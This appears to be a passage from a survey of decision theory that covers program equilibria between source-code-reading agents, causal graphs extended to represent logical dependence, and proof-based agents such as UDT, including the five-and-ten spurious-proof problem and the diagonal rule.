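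The two programs can have different search limits. Critch extends the result to any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof of the other's cooperation, provided each one's limit is large enough for the length of the other's code and both limits exceed some threshold. This version is much more realistic than the original, though the theorem does not give a value for the threshold.

### Simulation that stops

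Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the simulation approach with a small change. The program cooperates with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it gives its own code to the opponent's program as input, runs that program, and copies the result.

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.01. The first has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates the second, which follows the same rule and may simulate the first, and so on. The probability that the chain continues past n simulations is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it contains 99 simulations, and it exceeds 500 less than 1% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating, and every program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

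Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the rounds take place only in simulation. A player who submits a program that always defects gets $4 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε dollars on average. That is $1.03 when ε is 0.01, and it stays below $3 if ε is less than 2/3. If a lone defector got 5, as in earlier examples, ε could not exceed 1/3, because above that an opponent could gain by defecting occasionally.

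*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and therefore the simulating program cooperates. This has the form □P → P, where P means that the simulating program cooperates and □P means that P is provable. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so both programs cooperate. They share neither code nor a method of prediction, so this is perhaps the clearest case of dependence that comes from mutual knowledge alone.

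Replacing proofs with probabilistic predictions is harder. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post, observes that Löb's theorem no longer helps. It considers NicerBot, a program that cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it predicts for its opponent, and notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. With the payoffs above, if NicerBot adds one percentage point, an opponent can cooperate 99% of the time, still receive cooperation every time, and earn $3.01 instead of $3.

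### More than two players

With three players, a program may need to simulate both of the others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.01, the tenth level alone contains more than 900 simulations on average, and the number grows with each level.

Simulating one opponent at random avoids this growth but can leave a program unable to tell whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, giving everyone 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, he gets 11. One punisher can only reduce that to 8, which is still more than 6. He drops to 5 if player 1 takes 3 from him and player 3 also defects. Player 1 therefore has to know whether player 3 is defecting to punish player 2 or defected first.

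The solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many entries come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on the same list with one or more entries removed from the front. All the simulations therefore stop at the same entry, and a program can check several simulated rounds to find who defected first. These programs can reach any payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each player strictly more than the punishment level.

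Without a shared list of random numbers, simulation cannot reproduce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Oesterheld explains part of the reason to Filan with an example in which a player called Alice uses her own random numbers to defect with a small probability. The other two players simulate her with different numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees her cooperate. If punishing her requires them to act together, she may go unpunished. Oesterheld expects that proof-based programs with shared random numbers could reach the full range of equilibria, but says nobody has published a proof.

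### Opponents that cooperate with everyone

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns $3 when it could have earned $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They compare it to a person with a cold infecting friends in return for the virus not mutating into something worse. Much of the world could count as a CooperateBot, and people don't generally think they owe it cooperation.

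An alternative, PrudentBot, requires two proofs before it cooperates: that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because it would have to prove that it never proves the false statement that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot therefore searches for the second proof with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no opponent can exploit it. The second test is essential because a program that uses only proofs about how its opponent treats it cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, which both provably cooperate with it.

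Oesterheld is less certain that exploiting CooperateBot is right. A clever opponent might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. This is a good reason for caution against an opponent who has studied program games, but not against a virus. No program can be best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everybody except that program.

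Ideally, an agent would check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the agent defected. PrudentBot's second test only approximates this, because it examines how the opponent treats a different program. Checking directly would require the agent to reason about a move it may not make. The same difficulty arises when an agent searches for proofs about its own actions.

### How much must the agents see?

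All of these methods require a lot of computation when programs are complicated. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible. Simulation only requires running the network, but *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, another forum post, notes that this can take a long time. Reducing ε makes it take longer. With ε at 0.1, two simulating programs need 9 simulations on average and a constant defector earns $1.30. With ε at 0.01, the defector earns only $1.03, but the programs need 99 simulations. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognize the repeating pattern and skip most of the work.

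The methods also assume that each program sees the code its opponent will run, which Barasz and colleagues acknowledge is artificial. Oesterheld thinks agents will usually see less than the full code in practice, partly because their owners have secrets to protect. He also has mixed feelings about full transparency, because it allows so many equilibria, including some in which a player gets barely more than the minimum the others could hold them to. Players who see less of each other's code may have fewer equilibria, and he cites some results on cooperation based on a similarity score in which only good equilibria remain.

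## Can a causal graph represent logical dependence?

An agent that knows its decision is linked to a twin's or a predictor's needs a way to include that link in its calculations. Statisticians and decision theorists represent causal links with causal graphs, and several authors have tried to extend these graphs to logical links. The extension is fairly easy once someone has worked out which computations are linked, but much harder when the agent has to work that out itself.

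### Observing and intervening

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In an example from *Decision theory*, a forum post by Salamon, the season affects whether it is sunny at a beach, and the sunshine and the day of the week both affect how many people come. Each node carries the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it).

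To work out how many people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we set the sunshine node to "sunny", ignore the arrow into it from the season, leave the day at Wednesday, and recalculate everything downstream. Judea Pearl, who developed the method, calls this an intervention. Unlike observing sunshine, setting the node gives us no reason to think it is summer. Causal decision theorists treat an act as an intervention, so on their view an agent should not count its act as evidence about anything upstream.

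A causal graph must also satisfy the Markov condition, which requires each node to be independent of everything not downstream of it once we know the values of its parents. Altair's two calculators violate this condition because their displays remain correlated for someone who knows the physical causes but not the product. Poellinger's *Computing Non-Causal Knowledge for Causal Reasoning* cites such violations as a reason to extend causal graphs.

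### A node for the shared computation

The physical graph of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma has arrows from the agent's move and the twin's move to the agent's payoff, but no arrow between the moves. Intervening on the agent's move therefore doesn't change the twin's move, and the agent defects. We could add a node for the programmer who installed the same code in both machines. This would explain why the moves match, but the intervention cuts the arrow from the programmer to the agent's move, so the agent still defects.

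Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a graph with an extra node for the algorithm's output and arrows from this node to both moves. The agent intervenes on the new node. Setting it to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 3 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

The graph can also represent an opponent whose move doesn't always match the algorithm's output. Suppose that 80% of the time the opponent makes the move the algorithm returns, and otherwise makes the opposite move. A node for this random variation has its own arrow into the opponent's move. The agent still cooperates, because 80% is above the threshold of 5/7 (about 71%).

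*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post about functional decision theory, describes a deterministic agent that is simulated three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button at a cost of $1, and the agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press. An agent that intervenes on the shared node compares gaining $997 if all three copies press with gaining nothing if none do, so it presses. A causal reasoner who thinks the other copies won't press expects only to lose $1 by pressing, even though it is impossible for only one copy to press. A commenter replied that causal decision theory can endorse the best policy if the copies can randomize. But it can also endorse never pressing, and does so more robustly.

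### Act, innards or algorithm?

Salamon distinguishes agents by the node on which they intervene. An agent that intervenes on its act is a causal decision theorist and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent could instead intervene on its innards, the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. Because Omega has scanned this circuitry, the intervention affects both the prediction and the act, so the agent takes one box. The graph needs no logical node for this. But the agent will cooperate with another agent, Clippy, in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if having cooperative innards would physically cause Clippy to cooperate.

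An agent that intervenes on the output of its algorithm takes one box too. It also cooperates with a Clippy that cannot scan it, provided it thinks Clippy is likely enough to be running the same algorithm. A reader asked how the nodes would look in a single graph, and another answered that arrows would run from the algorithm's output to the innards and from the innards to the act.

Timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, treats the agent's choice as the output of an algorithm. Its graph includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. The agent conditions on the known starting state of its own computation, which screens off whatever put it in that state, and then intervenes on the output. In functional decision theory, the agent also intervenes on the output, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as surgery on a variable for how the agent's decision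 function behaves, rather than how the agent's body behaves.

Salamon calls the computation "Platonic" because it is a mathematical object that exists in no particular place. One commenter on the post compares it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning materials. Another proposes relating the processes in two heads directly, as we can call two plants similar without supposing that both are instances of an ideal plant. This would avoid the metaphysics, but we would still need to work out which processes are related. The second commenter also warns that we may never learn whether two programs produce the same results for the same inputs.

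### Who draws the arrows?

The main objection to logical graphs is that an agent has to answer a hard logical question before it can draw one. The graph of the twin dilemma gives the right answer because the problem states that the players are copies. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognize its own algorithm if the opponent's version were disguised or written in a foreign programming language. No general procedure can decide whether any two programs compute the same function. Even a reliable method for finding exact copies would not be enough, because it would miss an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time.

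It is also unclear what else changes when the agent intervenes on a logical node. Soares and Fallenstein think a program that explicitly copies the agent's output should clearly change. They are less sure about programs that correlate with the agent's algorithm without referring to it, and about agents that rely on an imperfect model of it. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* makes a similar point about arithmetic, where supposing that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336 leaves open what else is different. If the supposition is literal, subtracting the same numbers from both sides gives 0 ≠ 0, and then no number is equal to itself. If it means that addition follows a different rule for some inputs, most of arithmetic might survive.

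Someone also has to find out where the arrows go in an ordinary causal graph, but experiments can often show this. Each of the following proposals raises the question of what could show where the logical links go.

### Treating the decision as a common cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify one-boxing without logical nodes. He distinguishes an act from the decision that leads to it, which he takes to be the agent's whole state of belief, desire and intention. A decision graph that includes this state is "reflexive" because the agent uses it to think about the causes of her own acts.

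Spohn thinks the idea is easiest to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours, and a brain scanner checks whether she has the intention. By noon the scan is over, so drinking brings no benefit, and it seems impossible to sincerely intend to drink. Spohn draws a single decision node before midnight, with arrows to the scanner's reading and to the drinking. An agent who evaluates her options at this node decides to drink, and at noon she carries out her decision without reconsidering it.

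In Newcomb's problem, Spohn's graph has arrows from the decision to the act and the prediction, and from those two to the payoff. Ellery Eells had drawn it differently, with some unknown factor influencing both the prediction and the decision. On Eells's graph, an agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she takes both boxes. On Spohn's graph, the decision is the common cause of the act and the prediction, so she decides to take one box.

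Spohn also explains how this graph relates to an ordinary one that has no decision node. When we delete a common cause from a graph, its two effects remain correlated, so we need an arrow between them. Normally the arrow would point from the earlier event to the later one, here from the prediction to the act, and an intervention on the act would remove the arrow. Spohn makes it point from the act to the prediction instead. He says it represents only the trace of the omitted common cause, not backward causation.

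He limits this treatment to cases where the decision itself is the common cause. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he sees no reason to abstain. If the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would try not to have it.

Spohn avoids the main objection because all the arrows in his full graph are ordinary causal ones, which experiments can in principle test. But the decision has to come early enough to influence the prediction, and people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide when standing in front of the boxes. Spohn answers that they may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Like the proposal in which the agent intervenes on its innards, his method also seems not to help with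 twins in sealed rooms, because neither twin's decision physically affects the other's.

### Links without a direction

In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn and reaches one-boxing by adding a new type of link to causal graphs. These links, called "epistemic contours", are undirected and represent non-causal knowledge, such as a mathematical relation or an overlap in meaning between two variables.

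In his dissertation, Poellinger defines a contour as a one-to-one function between the values of two variables, together with its inverse, so knowing either value is enough to determine the other. Intervening on a variable cuts the arrows into it but leaves its contours intact, so the intervention also changes any variable connected to it by a contour.

For the twin dilemma, we could draw a contour between the two moves that pairs "cooperate" with "cooperate" and "defect" with "defect". An agent that intervenes on its own move then changes the twin's move as well, and compares 3 with 1. But this graph wrongly implies that if a technician forced one machine to print "defect", the other machine would print it too. A contour is supposed to join variables that nobody can change separately, so it belongs between the two programs' outputs as mathematical facts, with an ordinary arrow from each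 output to the corresponding machine. The agent must then intervene on one of these logical facts, as in functional decision theory.

The one-to-one requirement also excludes many logical links. For example, Dai's program that returns the first bit of another program's output depends on that output, but the first bit doesn't determine the rest. Representing a predictor who is right 99% of the time also requires a more complicated graph, in which a contour connects the agent's output to the result of the predictor's simulation and an arrow leads from that result to a prediction that is occasionally wrong.

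Contours also create a risk of circularity. Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and a contour joins C to A. Intervening on C should not affect its causes, but here it changes A. Poellinger excludes such cases by requiring that the graph contain no cycle after we merge variables joined by a contour. This requirement would rule out a contour between act and prediction when both boxes are transparent, because what the agent sees depends on the prediction and affects the act.

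Contours avoid part of the main objection because they don't require deciding which of two equivalent computations comes first. But whoever draws the graph must already know which variables to connect and what function relates their values.

### Nodes for policies

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives every ordinary node an extra parent representing the mechanism that sets the node's probabilities. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule, or policy.

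In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's policy to its act and to the predictor's mechanism, and from the mechanism to the prediction. If the boxes are transparent, another arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what the predictor did. An agent that conditions on seeing the million gains nothing by leaving the $1,000, so it takes both boxes. An agent that intervenes on its policy, without conditioning on what it sees, influences the prediction and therefore takes one box.

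The transparent version can be badly defined. If the predictor tries to predict the act itself, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes when the million is there and one box when it is missing will always prove her wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the policy. The predictor fills the box if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. With 99% accuracy, agents that take both boxes expect $11,000. Agents committed to taking only that box when it is full expect $990,010, since they can still take the $1,000 when it is empty.

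They draw the twin dilemma in two ways. In the physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause of the two policies. In the logical-causal graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, because intervening on the policy means changing how the source code compiles everywhere. The arrow reflects the agent's point of view, so the twin would draw it in the opposite direction.

MacDermott and colleagues then classify decision theories by what the agent chooses and how it evaluates that choice. Agents that choose an act condition on their observations, and agents that choose a policy do not:

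| Choice and evaluation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, by conditioning (evidential decision theory) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Act, by physical intervention (causal decision theory) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Act, by logical intervention | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Policy, by conditioning | One box | One box | Cooperate |
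| Policy, by physical intervention | One box | One box | Defect |
| Policy, by logical intervention (functional decision theory) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The fifth row is especially useful because it separates two features of functional decision theory, choosing a policy and using logical causation. An agent that chooses a policy can take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without any notion of logical causation, because its policy physically influences the predictor. But the same agent defects against a twin. It would also need evidential reasoning or a logical graph to cooperate.

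MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that functional decision theory has an "epistemic problem". Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to measure the effects of a logical intervention. Assigning a new policy to one copy of an agent does not show what would happen if the shared code compiled differently everywhere. By contrast, researchers could find the probabilities that an evidential theory needs by observing similar agents facing the same decision. They could find those that a causal theory needs by assigning acts at random, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments.

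They suggest that choosing a policy by conditioning is probably an adequate substitute. It needs no logical interventions, and it seems to disagree with functional decision theory only on problems whose definition philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion. This is a reasonable way to avoid the main objection for someone who mainly wants functional decision theory's verdicts, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks an agent should cooperate because its decision determines its twin's, rather than because the two are correlated.

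### What should the agent forget?

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to keep logical interventions and explain them in more detail. It starts with an ambiguity that ordinary causal graphs hide. An intervention could mean cutting the links into the decision node and then supposing the node has a certain value. It could also mean first forgetting the values of all nodes downstream of the decision, and then doing the same.

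According to the post, these definitions agree for physical causation because everything downstream is in the future, so the agent can't have observed it. This holds in ordinary cases, but in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern discusses agents that have evidence about the outcome of their choice, and argues that causal graphs need a new way of updating on such evidence. With logical links, the problem can arise without exotic evidence, since an agent may easily have observed something that depends on what its algorithm returns.

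*Operationalizing FDT* illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 units, payment costs 1, and the driver always predicts correctly whether the agent will pay. "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays". An agent that keeps its knowledge of being in town compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing, and refuses. An agent that forgets this fact before intervening compares 999 with 0, because the driver would leave a refusing agent in the desert. It therefore pays, without having to disregard everything else it has observed.

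Forgetting downstream facts and cutting incoming links are separate steps, so there are four possible rules. In the hitchhiker's case, assuming the agent has made no earlier commitment, they give these results:

| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming links** | Refuses | Pays |
| **Leave incoming links** | Refuses (evidential decision theory) | Pays |

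The two rules that pay disagree in a case called logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of dying. An agent that leaves the incoming links in place burns the money, because doing so is a sign that it will live, while an agent that cuts them does not. The post leaves open which rule is better. It suggests that the case may be impossible, because it is hard to see how an agent could prove such a statement if its choice had no logical influence on its death.

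To follow either rule, the agent has to know which facts are downstream and be able to forget a fact without forgetting how it relates to others. For example, a driver's prediction is only worth influencing if the agent remembers that the driver can predict what the agent will do.

### Can independence define logical causation?

The post proposes defining the direction of logical links through conditional independence, as statisticians sometimes do for physical causes. For example, let A be the statement that the trillionth digit of pi is odd, B that the trillionth digit of *e* is odd, and C that both are odd. Before doing any calculation, a reasoner can give A and B probabilities of 1/2 each and treat them as independent. If the reasoner learns that C is false, the probability of A falls to 1/3. If it then learns that B is true, the probability of A falls to zero. So A and B are independent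 at first but become dependent given C.

The simplest graph with this pattern has arrows from A and B to C. If C were a common cause of A and B, or a link in a chain between them, A and B would be dependent at first and independent given C. We can therefore infer from the probabilities that C is downstream of A and B, although all three statements are timeless.

The method needs at least three variables. If the only variables are an agent's output and an infallible prediction of it, an arrow in either direction fits the probabilities equally well. If the predictor sometimes makes random errors, these can play the role of B in the example and show that the prediction is downstream of the output. According to the post, different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but real cases should contain enough other variables to settle the direction. Exact copies are a hard case for this reply because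 their outputs are related in the same way to everything else.

Another problem is that the dependence disappears once the reasoner has worked out the answers, as with the two calculators. The reasoner can then infer nothing about the graph from the probabilities. The post considers three ways around this.

One approach is to give the agent a model of the world that assigns probabilities to logical facts and can forget some of them. The agent might return to an earlier state of the model or erase the arguments that led to a conclusion. This partly answers the main objection, because the agent no longer has to know whether an unfamiliar program is equivalent to its own, only to assign some probability that the two match. But the post offers no specific method of forgetting, and the graph can be no more accurate than the probabilities. If the model treats a disguised copy as unrelated to the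 agent, the graph will have no link between them.

Another option is to take the probabilities from an earlier state of a logical inductor, an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements. This makes it clearer where the probabilities come from, but someone must choose how far back to go. A state that is too early may not reflect the link between two programs, and a later one may already contain the answer. There may be no suitable state in between.

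The remaining proposal, which does not require forgetting, borrows the idea of algorithmic mutual information. For two strings X and Y, this is K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces its argument. The strings share information if a single program that produces both can be shorter than two separate programs combined. Similarly, two logical facts would be dependent if their shortest proofs shared some structure, so that a proof of one helped in proving the other. Since people are often confident of facts they can't prove, the post suggests extending this to less rigorous arguments.

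This would answer the main objection most directly, since the link would come from the facts themselves and not from anyone's ignorance. But it is doubtful whether shared proof structure is the right kind of link. Calculating the trillionth digit of pi involves most of the steps needed to calculate the next digit, so the two proofs would share much of their structure. Yet someone who learns the first digit has no reason to change their expectations about the next. The post itself says that the resulting graphs would need to be checked against intuitions about logical causation.

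The post's full procedure still begins with an intuitive guess at the graph. The agent then compares the guess with the conditional independences among its probabilities and revises the graph where they disagree. According to the post, a proper formalization would eliminate the guess. For now, the procedure lets an agent test a set of links only after the agent has thought of them.

The proposal also inherits a problem from evidential decision theory. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a person wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any other awakening. One common rule favors hypotheses with more awakenings and so gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she also credits her decision to bet on tails with the winnings from both awakenings, she counts the extra awakening twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1, when 2 to 1 would be fair. To prevent this, the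 post proposes that agents never update on observations, although arguments may still change their beliefs. An agent must then treat a sum it does in its head differently from the same sum done on a calculator, a boundary the post calls "arbitrary and ugly".

Forgetting downstream facts also does not help when counterfactual mugging uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent's decision does not influence the digit, so an agent that has worked out the digit still knows it and refuses to pay. According to the post, the agent would pay only if it also adopted a separate policy of ignoring some of what it had learned by reasoning.

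## How can an agent find dependences that are not written into the problem?

An agent that can reason directly about programs doesn't need a graph. If the environment is a program that runs, copies or predicts the agent, the code of the two programs determines what depends on the agent's output. The agent can try to work out these dependences from the code.

### World programs and mathematical intuition

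In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives the agent S a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on, which are the possible worlds it cares about. A utility function assigns a value to each combination of execution histories E₁, E₂ and so on, where an execution history is a record of everything a program does when it runs. When S receives input X, it considers each possible output Y and estimates how likely each combination of histories is if S returns Y on X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility:

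Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

The probabilities P_Y come from a subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" and leaves unspecified. If a world program calls S on input X, it receives Y, and the subroutine can easily trace what happens next. Dai calls the results computational consequences. But a world program may call a different program that always agrees with S, and the subroutine then has to detect that agreement. Dai calls the effects of Y that depend on such agreement logical consequences.

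In counterfactual mugging, for example, suppose the subroutine estimates that Omega's predictor returns "pays" with probability p if S pays on heads, and with probability q if S refuses. Paying costs $100 half the time, so it is better than refusing when 0.5 × $10,000 × (p − q) exceeds 0.5 × $100, which happens when p is more than one percentage point higher than q.

S never updates the probabilities of its world programs, but it can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones, and before each draw S states the probability that the next ball will be red. S prefers the outputs with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing. After one red ball, the best output is 4/9, and after two it is 3/8. Ordinary updating gives the same answers, because S's output on "two reds so far" affects the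 score only in the orders that start with two reds.

Dai lists two open problems: how to handle logical uncertainty, and how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. The design therefore relies on the mathematical intuition to find dependences without explaining how.

### A world without parameters

In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is a function of a variable that the controller sets. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, points out that Dai's agent has no such variable. Its world is a constant program, one that takes no input, so the code alone fixes the output. Nesov illustrates this with three versions of Newcomb's problem. In the table, the agent returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

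| Program | Payoff in dollars |
|---|---|
| world() | 1,000,000 × [agent() = 1] + 1,000 × [agent() = 2] |
| world2() | 1,000,000 × [agent2() = 1] + 1,000 × [agent() = 2] |
| world3(action) | 1,000,000 × [agent2() = 1] + 1,000 × [action = 2] |

In world(), the predictor runs the agent's own program. Here the agent can simply replace both calls to agent() with a constant and run the result. The constant 1 gives $1,000,000 and the constant 2 gives $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

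In world2(), the predictor is a separate program, agent2(), which returns the same output as agent() but may have very different code. The simple method now changes only the second term. If agent2() returns a fixed value c, the agent compares 1,000,000 × [c = 1] with the same amount plus 1,000, so taking both boxes seems better by $1,000 whatever c is. The agent therefore returns 2, agent2() does too, and the payoff is $1,000.

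The third version makes this error more tempting because the agent is told explicitly that its action enters through a parameter. The prediction matters just as much, but the parameter distracts from it. Nesov calls this "explicit dependence bias". A causal decision theorist would deny that this is a bias, since causal decision theory recommends holding the prediction fixed.

Nesov's remedy is to substitute the agent for the parameter, giving world3(agent()), and then to discard the record of where the agent was substituted. The result is the same program as world2(). The agent must work out from the code which parts of the program vary with its decision, and it will find that the prediction is one of them if it can show that agent2() and agent() return the same output.

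The agent can control this program's output even though the code already fixes that output. If the agent can prove that the payoff is $1,000,000 whenever agent() = 1, it determines the payoff by returning 1. Nesov calls this "ambient control", because the agent may exert it from anywhere in the world program and has to find out where.

### Searching for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a procedure that finds such links without any mathematical intuition. The agent has the source code of both agent() and world(), and proceeds as follows:

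1. It goes through all proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, up to some maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof establishes a statement of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", it records a and u.
3. At the end of the search, it picks the record with the largest u.
4. It returns the corresponding a and stops.

In the first version of Newcomb's problem, the agent quickly proves from the code of world() alone that returning 1 gives $1,000,000 and returning 2 gives $1,000. In the second version, it must first prove that agent2() = agent(), which may take much longer. The agent discovers a disguised copy of itself only if a short enough proof exists.

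At most one of the agent's two conditionals has a true premise, because agent() returns only one value. The other is vacuously true, since logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. But the agent makes the premise of its chosen conditional true by acting on it, so it gets the payoff it expects.

The rejected action also appears to have definite consequences, although it is logically impossible. Suppose the agent could prove both "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 2,000". Together these imply that agent() is not 2. The agent could then prove, in a few more steps, that returning 2 gives a trillion dollars, since anything follows from a false premise. It would return 2 to get that payoff, and the two original conditionals would then contradict each other. So if the formal system is consistent, and the search is long enough to include the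 extra steps, the agent finds only one payoff for each action.

The agent in Slepnev's post can't use this argument to conclude that it will return 1 and so derive a contradiction from returning 2. The argument assumes that the agent's formal system is consistent, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. The agent can therefore know all its own code and still treat both actions as possible.

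### The five-and-ten problem

The procedure can still go wrong. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyzes a simple universe in which the agent can take $5 or $10 and receives that amount. The obvious proofs show that taking $10 is better, but a different kind of agent may never find them. Suppose it stops searching for proofs about an action once it finds one, and suppose Peano arithmetic can prove that this agent would find any proof of "if I take $10, I get $0" before any proof that gives taking $10 another value.

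Let A be the agent's action and U its payoff, with □P again meaning that Peano arithmetic proves P. Then:

1. Peano arithmetic proves "if A = 5, then U = 5" from the universe's code, and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose □(A = 5).
3. Then □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one action.
4. Then □(if A = 10, then U = 0), because a conditional with a false premise is true.
5. The agent finds the proof in step 4 before any other proof about taking $10. It therefore values $5 at 5 and $10 at 0, and takes the $5.
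6. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 2 to 5, so it proves □(A = 5) → A = 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves A = 5.

If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent takes $5. The proof in step 4 is valid, but it is called spurious because the $0 has nothing to do with what the universe pays. The agent never discovers the error because it never takes the $10.

The order of the search is essential. Without it, the same pattern of argument would also prove that the agent takes $10, and the two conclusions cannot both be true. Benson-Tilsen works out the effect of the order for an agent that goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and keeps the first provable one. Leaving ties aside, this agent takes $5 exactly when the first number on its $10 list is lower than both 5 and the first number on its $5 list. For example, it takes $5 if the $10 list starts with 0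 and the $5 list starts with 5. If we change that 0 to 20, it takes $10, although the universe is the same.

Slepnev's original procedure avoids this trap if its length limit is high enough, because it keeps the largest payoff it finds rather than the first. But the world program doesn't determine how high the limit must be. An agent can also be vulnerable if it gets its proofs from elsewhere. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof that some action is best, checks it, and follows it if it is valid. A malicious source can mislead this agent with a spurious proof, which passes the check because it contains no mistake.

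Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty either. A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. A harmful estimator assigns 99% probability to both "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". The agent therefore returns 2, which makes both statements true, the first only because its condition is false. Dai's mathematical intuition could therefore have an excellent record of accuracy and still lead to ruinous choices, because the truth of a conditional about an untaken action does not show what that action would have led to.

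### The diagonal rule

Nesov proposed a way to block spurious proofs, which Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds into a new agent:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, it finds a payoff u for which Peano arithmetic proves "if A = a, then U = u".
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

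Step 1 is the diagonal rule, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". In Newcomb's problem, suppose Peano arithmetic proved that one-boxing pays $42, in addition to the correct proof that it pays $1,000,000. Peano arithmetic would then also prove that the agent does not take one box. The diagonal rule would make the agent take one box, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. If Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, no such proof exists. The rule is then never triggered, but its presence in the agent's code rules out such spurious proofs.

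The new model also replaces the length limit with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program eventually stops. Nobody can build an agent with such an oracle, but it could find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. An ordinary search can rule out proofs only up to some length, so an agent relying on one could never be sure that step 1 does not apply. The oracle also makes the agent's choice optimal in the sense that, if the formal system proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

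The model covers Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical players with identical payoffs. It fails at step 2 if some action has no provable payoff. Commenters on the post said that this often happens when players have different payoffs or programs, and that they had no good solution for such games.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents that go through lists of payoffs, one search order guarantees the best result in every universe of the kind he considers. The agent must start each list with the highest payoff any action could have. This order has the same effect as the diagonal rule. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action earns the highest payoff, so the agent would have a reason to take it.

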